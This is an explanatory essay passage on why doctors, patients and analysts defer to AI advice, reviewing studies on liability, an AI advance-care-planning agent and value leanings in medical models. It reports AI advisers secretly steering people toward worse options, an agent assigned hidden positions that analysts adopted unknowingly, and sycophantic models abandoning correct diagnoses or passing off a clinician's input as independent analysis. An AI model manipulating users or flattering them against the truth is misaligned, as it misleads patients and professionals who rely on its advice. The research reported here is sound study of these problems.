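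Nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts. Hildt suggests that they may have lacked training with the system or confidence in it, and that its many false alarms may have put them off, because an ambulance sent unnecessarily is unavailable to someone who needs it. Effort may also have mattered. Accepting an alert meant dispatching an ambulance and talking a caller through resuscitation, so in this case ignoring it was easier.

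### When deferring is the better policy

People who believe a system is more accurate than they are may be right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses what philosophers call the track-record argument. According to this argument, if an adviser is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers outright, because mixing in your own judgement lowers your accuracy.

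Suppose a doctor and an AI system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients. The doctor diagnoses 70 correctly and the system 80. They agree on 70 patients, and both are right on 60 of those. On the 30 where they disagree, the system is right on 20 and the doctor on 10.

The doctor gets 70 right if she always keeps her own answer, 80 if she always follows the system, and 75 if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin. Following the system only some of the time is therefore worse than always following it, unless she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

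To see how much ability she needs, let *a* be the share of the system's 20 useful corrections that she accepts, and *k* the share of her own 10 right answers that she keeps. She then gets 60 + 20*a* + 10*k* patients right, which is more than 80 only if

*k* > 2 × (1 − *a*)

Suppose that when a clinician and the system disagree, the system is right twice as often as she is. To do better than she would by accepting all its advice, she has to catch a share of the bad advice more than twice as large as the share of the good advice she rejects. If she rejects 10% of the good advice, she has to catch more than 20% of the bad, and if she rejects 40%, she has to catch more than 80%. If the system were right nine times as often as she is, rejecting 10% of the good advice would mean she had to catch 90% of the bad just to break even.

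*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes how often people follow advice from how well they tell situations apart. Training that only makes doctors more sceptical will both raise *k* and lower *a*, which may cause more errors when the system is good.

People often seem to fall short of this standard. The medical reference service epocrates reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with a model got better results when they were better than the model and worse results when the model was better. It also reports that highly expert decision-makers are the most averse to algorithms. The experience that protected some of Rosbach's pathologists from bad advice may therefore also lead them to reject good advice.

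However, a system that is right more often on average may still be worse than the doctor for some patients. Suppose a system that learned almost entirely from adults is correct for 90% of adults and 50% of children, while the doctor is correct for 70% of both. If one patient in ten is a child, the system is right more often overall, 86% to 70%. But the doctor can reach 88% by following it for adults and ignoring it for children. She only needs to know which patients the system works well for, and doesn't have to spot its individual errors.

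Lange recommends deferring by default to a system with a well-established advantage, except in four cases: the patient's case lies outside the area in which the system has been validated; there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error; a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it; or the user knows something the system probably did not consider, such as that the patient stopped taking her heart tablets last week. The last exception is easy to overlook because, as Lange warns, people may assume that a system with a good record has already taken their reasons into account. Lange thinks few current systems have earned default deference, although some narrow, well-tested imaging tools come close.

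The arithmetic above also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If each of the system's 20 errors did twice as much harm as each of the doctor's 30, she would do less harm by ignoring the system. Someone also has to keep measuring how accurate the system and the doctors are, which becomes harder if doctors no longer practise judging for themselves.

A system may have no track record to support its recommendations on preference-sensitive decisions. It might predict better than any doctor how much dialysis would extend an 84-year-old woman's life, but that is not evidence that it can judge whether she should want the treatment. Hildt makes this point about a tool trained on the past decisions of ethics committees. Patients and doctors may think the tool has more authority than they do, although such dilemmas usually have no objectively correct answer.

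### Fear of a lawsuit

A doctor who thinks the system is wrong may still hesitate to overrule it because of how that would look if she turned out to be mistaken. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react, in a study published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered malpractice suits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other. Some read that no AI was involved, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that an AI had found it.

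According to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), participants considering a case about a missed brain bleed sided with the plaintiff just over 56% of the time when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, they sided with the plaintiff 78.7% of the time when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more often than when it had agreed with the radiologist.

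Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, support for the plaintiff fell from a half to about a third if participants knew the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Bernstein explains that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes errors. Another possible explanation for this particular comparison is that a low error rate would suggest that a bleed even the AI missed must have been very hard to see.

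These results give radiologists a reason to go along with the AI's alarms, but much less reason to accept its all-clears. A radiologist who wrongly dismissed an alarm fared far worse than one with no AI, while one who shared the AI's mistake fared about the same or slightly better. Bernstein therefore worries that doctors will practice defensive medicine, ordering follow-up scans mainly to protect themselves. The incentive is also one-sided, because a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm spares the patient a needless scan but gets no credit from a jury, since the case never reaches one.

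An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults had a similar result for treatment decisions. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a non-standard treatment are probably safer from a lawsuit than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

Jurors also seem to care how the doctor reached her decision. In a follow-up by Bernstein's group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. 75% blamed the radiologist when she had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that practices would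 have to weigh the extra time needed to read every scan twice against the lower risk.

It is less clear whether any of this changes what doctors do. Bernstein's participants were lay people responding to invented cases, and Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents for how AI affects malpractice liability. Fear of lawsuits can't explain the results of Rosbach or Vinas, whose participants followed wrong advice even though they faced no legal risk. That fear would add to the other causes, as would the wish to avoid blame for a death, which can affect families as well as doctors.

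In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. By itself, such a shield might give doctors more reason to defer to AI. It would protect a doctor who followed bad advice but not one who overruled a correct warning, because the AI would not have caused the harm.

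## Agreement with AI on questions of value

Suppose a man with advanced cancer agrees with an AI that doctors should try to restart his heart if it stops. No later scan or operation will show whether he was right to agree, and the recommendation may change what he says he wants.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied this kind of agreement in Singapore. They built ACPAgent, an experimental system meant to learn a person's wishes and represent them once she no longer can, and tested it in workshops with 15 people aged 40 or over. The participants reported agreeing with 65 of its 75 recommendations about resuscitation, or 86.7%. Most of this agreement can be explained more simply, without assuming that the system understood them.

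### How the workshops ran

Each participant first selected what mattered to her, including daily activities such as work or time with loved ones, and goals such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. She rated how she would balance a longer life against pain and against cost on two ten-point scales. She then read five scenarios and decided whether she would want CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the attempt to restart a stopped heart) in each. The first was a treatable illness such as an infection, and the last was the final weeks of life with relatives in dispute.

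Sim and colleagues had the participant record her choice before seeing the agent's, to guard against too much trust. She then pressed a button, and the agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave its recommendation with an account of its thinking and its reasons. She reported whether she agreed and could tell the agent what else to consider. "Training" the agent meant only that the system added her latest answers to the prompt for the next scenario.

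### What the 86.7% contains

Some of the 65 agreements came from people who had just chosen the opposite. Sim and colleagues published every choice, and a count of them gives these totals:

| | Participant reported agreeing | Participant reported disagreeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent matched her own choice | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Agent contradicted her own choice | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Total | 65 | 10 | 75 |

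Only the 19 contradictions can show reliance, and participants sided with the agent in 9 of them (47%). That figure measures the agent's influence much better than 86.7% does, though it is very imprecise.

The matches don't show much understanding either. A doctor who had never met the participants could have recommended CPR for everyone in the first two scenarios and for nobody in the last three. She would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, only three fewer than the agent. (This rule has the advantage of hindsight, but it's also roughly what the prognoses would suggest.)

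ACPAgent seems to have done little more than repeat each person's last answer. From the second scenario on, it made 60 recommendations, and 57 of them matched the participant's choice in the previous scenario. Many of these would have matched anyway, because people often made the same choice twice in a row. The 17 cases in which someone's choice changed are more informative. The agent recommended the old choice in 15 of them and the new one in two. It matched 44 of these 60 choices in total, and a program that only repeated the last answer would have matched 43.

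The pattern is easiest to see in the record of one participant, P10, a 51-year-old man who had never heard of advance care planning before:

| Scenario | P10's own choice | Agent's recommendation | Did P10 report agreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable illness | CPR | CPR | Yes |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years to live | CPR | CPR | Yes |
| Bedbound after chemotherapy | No CPR | CPR | Yes |
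| Nursing home, with worries about cost | CPR | No CPR | Yes |
| Weeks to live, relatives in dispute | No CPR | CPR | Yes |

P10 agreed with the agent every time, even though three of its five recommendations contradicted what he had just chosen. After the first scenario, every recommendation was his own previous choice.

The most likely cause is the prompt, which contained the answers from the previous round. This would also explain why most of the agent's errors favoured treatment. In 13 of the 19 contradictions it recommended CPR to someone who had refused it, and in the other six it recommended against CPR for someone who wanted it. Participants tended to go from accepting CPR to refusing it as the scenarios got worse, so an agent that followed their previous answers would recommend CPR too often even if the model had no bias towards prolonging life.

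Two participants made similar complaints. P13 said the agent "just followed what I want". P14 called it "very agreeable" and wanted it to be more critical and to help him break down the scenarios. He had chosen CPR in all five, including the one in which he had weeks to live and was barely conscious. The agent recommended CPR each time, whereas a good nurse would probably have asked him why he wanted it.

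### Why people endorsed the opposite of their own choice

Sim and colleagues had not expected the nine reversals. They took the reversals as a sign that the agent had influenced participants, and suggested that its detailed reasoning helped them reflect. But a participant might also endorse the opposite of her own choice because she had never really made up her mind, or out of courtesy to a system she was training. The agent might also have helped her see what she had wanted all along.

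Participants' later choices give some evidence that the agent influenced them. Twelve participants refused CPR in the third scenario, in which they were bedbound after chemotherapy. At least four of them then endorsed the agent's recommendation of CPR, and three of those four chose CPR for themselves in the fourth scenario, while none of the other eight did. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the agent had no effect, but the pattern was found after the fact in a very small group.

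The same pattern would appear if some people were undecided, since an undecided person is more likely both to accept a contradiction and to answer differently next time. Two men, P7 and P10, each changed their own choice three times over the five scenarios. The agent contradicted these two a total of 6 times, and they sided with it in 5 of those cases. The other participants together sided with it in 4 of 13 cases.

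The form also made undecided people look decided. P8 said having to answer yes or no put him "in a difficult spot", because he would have liked to attach conditions to either answer. P15 suggested percentages, such as 60% yes and 40% no. Someone 55% in favour of CPR has to tick "yes", and a minute later she can accept a good argument for "no" without having changed her mind much. P12 wanted the agent to describe how much she would suffer. She said that without this information she would ask for CPR, assuming she would return to normal.

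Whether the reversals were over-reliance depends partly on how firm the original preferences were. If a woman firmly wants no CPR and the agent talks her into accepting it, the agent has overridden her values. If she has no firm wish, there is nothing to override, but the agent may have partly created the preference she states. That is still a problem, because doctors may one day treat her answer as her considered wish.

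Participants probably agreed with the agent partly out of courtesy. The researchers had asked them to treat the exercise as training, and the form included the question "Do you agree with my decision for you?", which a trainee might ask. Anyone who said no had to explain where the agent had gone wrong, and each researcher was watching only one or two participants. One participant, P4, said "I do trust it because I trained it". But people rejected the agent's recommendation in ten cases, and some criticised it freely in the group discussion, so courtesy can't have held them back much. It also doesn't explain why three people chose CPR in the next scenario, when they were answering for themselves again.

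The most hopeful interpretation is that the agent helped people understand their own values. The paper's title comes from P6, who said the bot gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". However, she refused CPR in all five scenarios, and the agent recommended against it each time. Her remark is good evidence that a language model can put a settled wish into words, but she never had to choose between her own decision and a different recommendation.

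Clarification is a less plausible explanation for the people who reversed their choices. At least seven of the nine reversals returned someone to their choice from the previous scenario, in which the imagined illness was different and usually less severe. A reminder of an earlier choice can be useful if it shows a person that she is being inconsistent. But if P10 had discovered his values in the third scenario, he would probably not have endorsed CPR, then no CPR, then CPR again in three successive scenarios.

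The reversals look most like influence on people who were not yet sure, but confirming this would take a different study. Researchers could ask the same questions a week later without the agent. People's new answers should last if the agent helped them clarify what they wanted, but not if they agreed out of politeness. Researchers could also have the agent argue for a randomly chosen side. If people then endorsed whichever side it took, it is unlikely that all of them were discovering their true values.

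The workshops also cannot show that the agent's *reasons* caused the agreement. Every participant saw the recommendation together with its reasons, so it is unknown how many would have changed their answer after seeing only "CPR" or "no CPR". Sim and colleagues acknowledge that describing the agent as personalised may have raised people's trust in it.

### When a coin decides what the AI recommends

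A trial published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026 randomly assigned which side the AI took, though in data analysis rather than medicine. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals who estimate the effects of policies from data. Each spent about an hour evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and then recommended either extending the service to all farms or closing it.

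*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make that had no correct answer. They had to decide, for example, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions were to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

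The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would have given 50%, since the coin would land on the analyst's own favourite half the time. Suppose the agent settled a share *s* of the choices, and the analysts made the rest as if it had said nothing. They would then match it in

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

of all cases. This equals 86% when *s* is 72%, which is also the effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report: the agent's support made an option 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen. With four choices from each of 50 people, the 86% is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way, or somewhat more because choices by the same person tend to go together. Even a generous allowance leaves it far above 50%.

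Most of the analysts had no view for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent contradicted them.

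IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that this was 53 points higher than when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7% changed sides without being contradicted. The Singapore study has no such baseline, so nobody can say how many of P10's reversals would have happened if the agent had given no opinion. The 7% probably understates how often people change sides on their own, because an AI's agreement is likely to make them more certain.

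The agent's side on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. However, the researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations knowing only which sides the coin had assigned on the four earlier choices, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, but it makes sense because the choice of what to measure can determine whether a programme looks worthwhile.

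Something similar could happen to the 84-year-old woman considering dialysis. Dialysis will probably look better if an AI summarises her options by months of survival, but comfort care may look better if it counts days spent at home. Even if she makes the final decision herself, the choice of measure could have steered her towards it.

### Whether the analysts noticed

KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent's opinions had been assigned. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

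These figures don't quite prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone who has to justify a choice normally gives reasons and leaves out who suggested them. Most of the analysts also remembered accurately what they had chosen. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading the analysts' explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. A doctor reading a patient's written wishes would be in the same position if an AI had helped to write them.

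IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. In the medical studies, experience gave some protection against wrong advice, perhaps because an experienced radiologist can see that a suggestion doesn't fit the scan. There is no such error to detect when both options are defensible.

The analysts also did better work with the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An expert who avoids the agent to keep her judgement independent may therefore make more mistakes in method or code. She may do better to use it for the parts that she or someone else can check, and make the judgement calls herself.

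The 86% may not apply directly to patients. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. They also had nothing personal at stake. A person deciding whether she wants CPR has probably thought more about her own death than these analysts had about how to weight farms, so she may be harder to persuade. But P10 had never heard of advance care planning. Illness, fear or a sense that the AI is better informed could also make a patient easier to persuade than a healthy professional.

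An agent without an assigned side would not be neutral either. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran one with no such instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin tosses in the trial spread the agent's influence evenly over both sides, but in ordinary use the same model would push nearly everyone the same way.

People also seem to be poor judges of whether an adviser has served them well. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases, including a weight-loss medication, or about emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. Some of the AI advisers secretly promoted an inferior option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 points for emotional problems.

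Most people still called these advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% said so of an adviser with a hidden aim, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. When the adviser with a hidden aim also used established influence tactics, the figure was 75.6%. The researchers designed one option in each scenario to be the best, so the study tested bad advice rather than advice on open questions. But if people can't tell when an adviser is steering them towards a worse option, they are unlikely to notice steering when neither option is worse.

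### What people say about machines and moral decisions

People are much warier of AI when researchers ask them about it in general terms. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in all. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read about advisers who had recommended what to do in a moral dilemma, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Half read about human advisers and half about AI systems.

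Across the studies, people were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human. They also distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to give it. Such advice judges an action by its total consequences, so it can favour sacrificing some people to save others. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human.

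That last result suggests that people judge an adviser separately from its advice. P14 or P10 could agree with every recommendation on the screen and still believe that a machine is the wrong adviser in the long run. That distrust may do little to protect them from being swayed. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment in which advice shifted people's views on a sacrifice, whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human.

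Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to withdrawing life support, a topic closer to the subject of ACPAgent, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. In eight experiments with 5,837 participants, people approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. They also approved less when the AI only recommended the withdrawal and a human decided.

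People judged the AI and the human alike in two conditions, when the decision was to keep life support on and when the doctor actively ended a patient's life at the patient's request, for example by lethal injection. A general dislike of AI in medicine would have shown up in these cases too, so participants seem to have objected more narrowly to a machine ending treatment for a patient who had not asked for it. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain its decisions accounted for part of the difference.

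### Objecting for others and agreeing for oneself

Sim's participants in Singapore and Laakasuo's participants were answering different questions, so their answers don't show that people say one thing about AI and do another. Laakasuo's participants judged a decision about someone else, who in the main experiments had not been able to take part in it. Sim's participants judged a recommendation about themselves, after telling the agent what they valued, and could reject its answer with a click.

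P7 reported agreeing with the agent in four of the five scenarios, including two in which it had contradicted his own choice. In the discussion afterwards, however, he said that a decision about life support was very painful and "the bot cannot make it". These positions are consistent, because someone can find a recommendation sensible and still want a person to be responsible for acting on it.

The direction of the recommendations may also have made agreement easier. In at least five of the nine reversals, people went from refusing CPR to accepting it, and Laakasuo's participants had no particular objection to an AI that kept a patient alive. ACPAgent might have met more resistance if it had more often recommended against CPR for people who wanted it, but there were only six such cases, too few to tell.

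Some people have reasons to prefer a machine. P12 said the agent could be better than relatives who "want you to live no matter what", and better than a doctor, who she believed had to perform CPR by law. P1 hoped the agent would spare her children guilt. She had chosen CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that everyone had tried. Both women wanted something that would follow their wishes when their families were too upset to, and they could want this without thinking that an AI is wiser than a human about death.

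That would require the agent to represent their wishes accurately, and agreement in a workshop is weak evidence that it does. Workshop participants could read each recommendation and object to it. A patient who needed ACPAgent to represent her would be unconscious or no longer able to decide, and Laakasuo's participants trusted an AI less than a human in that situation. She would also be sicker than when she last answered the agent's questions, so her wishes might have changed. In the workshops, the agent missed 15 of the 17 times that a change in circumstances changed someone's mind, and a patient in a coma could not correct such an error.

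## The values a model brings to its recommendation

Herdağdelen's agent picked the same options in 91% of runs even when nobody had assigned it a side. Medical models have similar leanings, so a doctor who defers to a model may adopt a value judgement that neither she nor her patient made.

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, give the example of a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short for his age. Two years of daily growth-hormone injections might make him slightly taller, or might do nothing. The decision depends partly on a probability, the chance that the injections work, and partly on utilities, the values someone attaches to the possible outcomes. In its simplest form, treatment is worthwhile if

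*p* × *G* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/*G*

where *p* is the chance of growing taller, *G* is how much the extra height would matter to the boy, and *B* is how much he would mind the injections and their risks. Suppose *p* is 30%. Treatment makes sense if the height matters four times as much to him as the burden (a threshold of 25%), but not if it matters only twice as much (50%). A system that just recommends treatment has in effect assumed some ratio of *B* to *G*, even if nobody entered one.

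Following up treated patients could test the system's estimate of *p* but not this ratio, and it is hard to say where the ratio came from. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, presumably without considering growth hormone. The instructions a model receives also matter. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the boy's case three times, telling it to answer as his doctor, his insurer and his parents, and its assessments differed.

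### How far a stated preference moves the recommendation

If a patient says what she wants, the model's own leaning should matter less. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with four models and two cases based on the notes of US Medicaid patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Each model was given each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 statements such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". In each of the 104 trials, the model recommended a treatment and scored its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

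| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Share of the four-point maximum | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 of 8 |

Basu's text gives these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the paper's table gives 13% to 27%. The lower figures appear to come from dividing by four twice.

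Even the corrected figures understate how responsive the models were. Four of the 12 statements, such as a request for a simple plan, gave no reason to change how aggressive the treatment was. Excluding those four, the average shifts were about 0.7 to 1.2 points. The models also had less than four points of room to move. A model that starts at 2, for example, can go up by three points but down by only one. Four of the remaining eight statements called for more aggressive treatment and four for less, so the average room for movement was two points, whatever the starting score. The models shifted by roughly a third to three fifths of that amount.

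A patient's clear preference could also erase the differences between models. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible whatever the side effects, all four models ended up at about 4. When she cared more about quality of life, they ended up between about 1 and 2.5. The default therefore matters most for patients who haven't stated a preference, perhaps because nobody asked or they are too ill to say.

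Every response to a stated preference reported that the model had taken the patient's values into account. This is weak reassurance, because the prompt told the models to do so and required them to fill in a true-or-false field about it. Gemini's score didn't move at all when the patient put quality of life first. That may have been reasonable, since its default was already cautious, but the "true" in that field doesn't help a doctor tell whether the preference made any difference. (Whether a model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer is a larger question.)

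The experiment was a pilot, with two cases and one run per condition. The models scored themselves, so one model's 3 may describe the same treatment as another's 2, and a half-point change may not reflect any change in care. Basu tried six ways of rewording the prompt or adding a second step, with GPT-5.2 on the chest-discomfort case. The best two raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, but none of the six had a statistically significant effect.

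### Inferring values from decisions

Another way to measure a model's values is to look at its choices instead of its own descriptions of those values. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a test of 50 dilemmas, each with two medically defensible options. A language model drafted the cases, and two physicians checked each one. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will.

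The method uses four principles from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly and sharing resources fairly). Each option scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each principle, Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. Chandak and colleagues then find the weights *w* that best fit a decision-maker's choices across all 50 cases:

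log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

Finally, they convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. Autonomy's share was 44% for the physicians as a group. It was lower for every model, ranging from 31% for Gemini 3 Pro to 6% for GPT-5.2.

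These shares exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and the remaining two principles don't matter. If we convert the shares back into weights, we can estimate that the physicians would choose the autonomy option about 56% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 48% and GPT-5.2 22%. The gap between the physicians and GPT-5.2 is still large, but much smaller than the sevenfold difference between their shares (44% and 6%).

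Physicians also differ greatly among themselves, giving autonomy shares that range from 17% to 81%. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than an individual physician might be. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) were further from it than 95% of physicians, and all four gave autonomy a share of 13% or less.

The comparison with physicians is more reliable than any one model's ranking of the four principles. When physicians scored the options again without seeing the original scores, a majority confirmed the original score in only 55% of instances. With the new scores, the models closest to and furthest from the physicians stayed the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals, and its members' priorities may differ from patients'.

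The models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, which is encouraging for anyone who consults several. But a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. If 100 patients face a dilemma that splits physicians 55 to 45, the advice each gets will depend on which physician they see. If they all consult the same model, nearly all may get the same answer. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture".

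Human advice isn't neutral either. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences do. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's approach can ask another doctor, while a patient who dislikes a model's recommendation may find that a second hospital uses the same model.

The consistency would matter less if the models adapted readily to what each patient wanted. Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden sentences in their cases and retested three models. The recommendation changed in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when they reran the original cases. As in Basu's experiment, the models responded to values, but often not enough to change the advice. Some of the unchanged recommendations may have been right, since the medical facts were the same.

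Results can be very different with another set of dilemmas. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases involving rare diseases and found much less variety. All 11 favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. This usually meant sharing resources equally rather than giving priority to the sickest.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. When autonomy was at stake, the GPT models' odds of choosing it were 5.7 times higher if an individual was deciding than if a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias", but they didn't take the same case and change only the decision-maker. Committees tend to face different problems from individuals, and nearly all of the justice cases involved committees, so the difference may be due as much to the dilemmas as to the models.

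### When a user's first thought comes back as advice

A model can also take on the views of the person using it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for 21 versions in all. Each version first worked on a case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and separately with a flawed list that left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

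The expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, on average, and the flawed list made them 5.4 points less likely. These figures don't show that good input helps more than bad input harms, because the expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, while the flawed list only omitted the answer. The effects also differed greatly between models. The flawed list made GPT-4o 29.8 points less likely to include the correct diagnosis and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

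The models also repeated some steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. On average, a version repeated 32% of these steps at least once in 20 runs, but only 5% of them in more than half of its runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them at least once.

Lopez and colleagues had prompted the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, so a doctor reading the output would have little reason to suspect copying. The researchers also used lists that real doctors had written for *From Tool to Teammate*. GPT-4o named three or more of the doctor's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when working alone, and in 79.4% when given the doctor's list. Most of this overlap came from the doctor's own list, but she could easily take it as a second opinion in her favour.

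How much a model's agreement is worth depends on how often it would have agreed with a wrong answer. In another part of the study, the researchers argued with models that had already chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis 100% of the time when it had been wrong, and to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time when it had been right. Suppose a doctor disagrees with GPT-4o, thinks she has a 60% chance of being right, and persuades it to change its answer. Her chance of being right is now

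(0.60 × 1.00) / (0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.97) = 61%

She has learned almost nothing. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting switched to the correct diagnosis 26.3% of the time and to the wrong one 6.2%. If she persuades that model, the same calculation gives 86%. But it would also have kept most of its own errors, so a model that switches less often isn't simply better.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) distinguishes models that accept a false medical claim in the first question from models that answer correctly and then back down when challenged. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model gave the correct diagnosis but within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome", a nonexistent condition that the simulated patient believed she had. The paper cites research finding that the systems used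 to score answers during training reward this kind of agreement.

The copying that Lopez and colleagues measured is harder to notice than sycophancy. With sycophancy, the user can see that the model is agreeing with her, but here the output presents the doctor's ideas as the model's own analysis. A doctor can avoid this by getting the model's answer before sharing her own view. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure also helped, restoring most or all of the lost diagnoses in the three models tested.

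Basu wants models to adjust more to what users tell them, and Lopez and colleagues often want them to adjust less. These aims are compatible because they concern different parts of the decision. The model should increase *G* if the 14-year-old's parents say that height matters enormously to him, but it should not change *p* if they say that the injections are sure to work.

But a model can agree with a patient too readily, even on questions of value. ACPAgent mostly repeated people's previous answers. If a fluent recommendation repeats an undecided patient's first guess, she may treat that guess as settled.

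### Labels for a model's values

If models have leanings, developers or hospitals could disclose them. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has proposed a "Values In the Model" label to do this. Kohane is also a co-author of ValuePrism, the rare-disease study and the growth-hormone paper. The idea comes from a project whose 2025 conference brought together clinicians, ethicists and technology companies. Rebecca Brendel, one of the participants, told Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics that doctors and patients are currently "operating in the dark" about these values.

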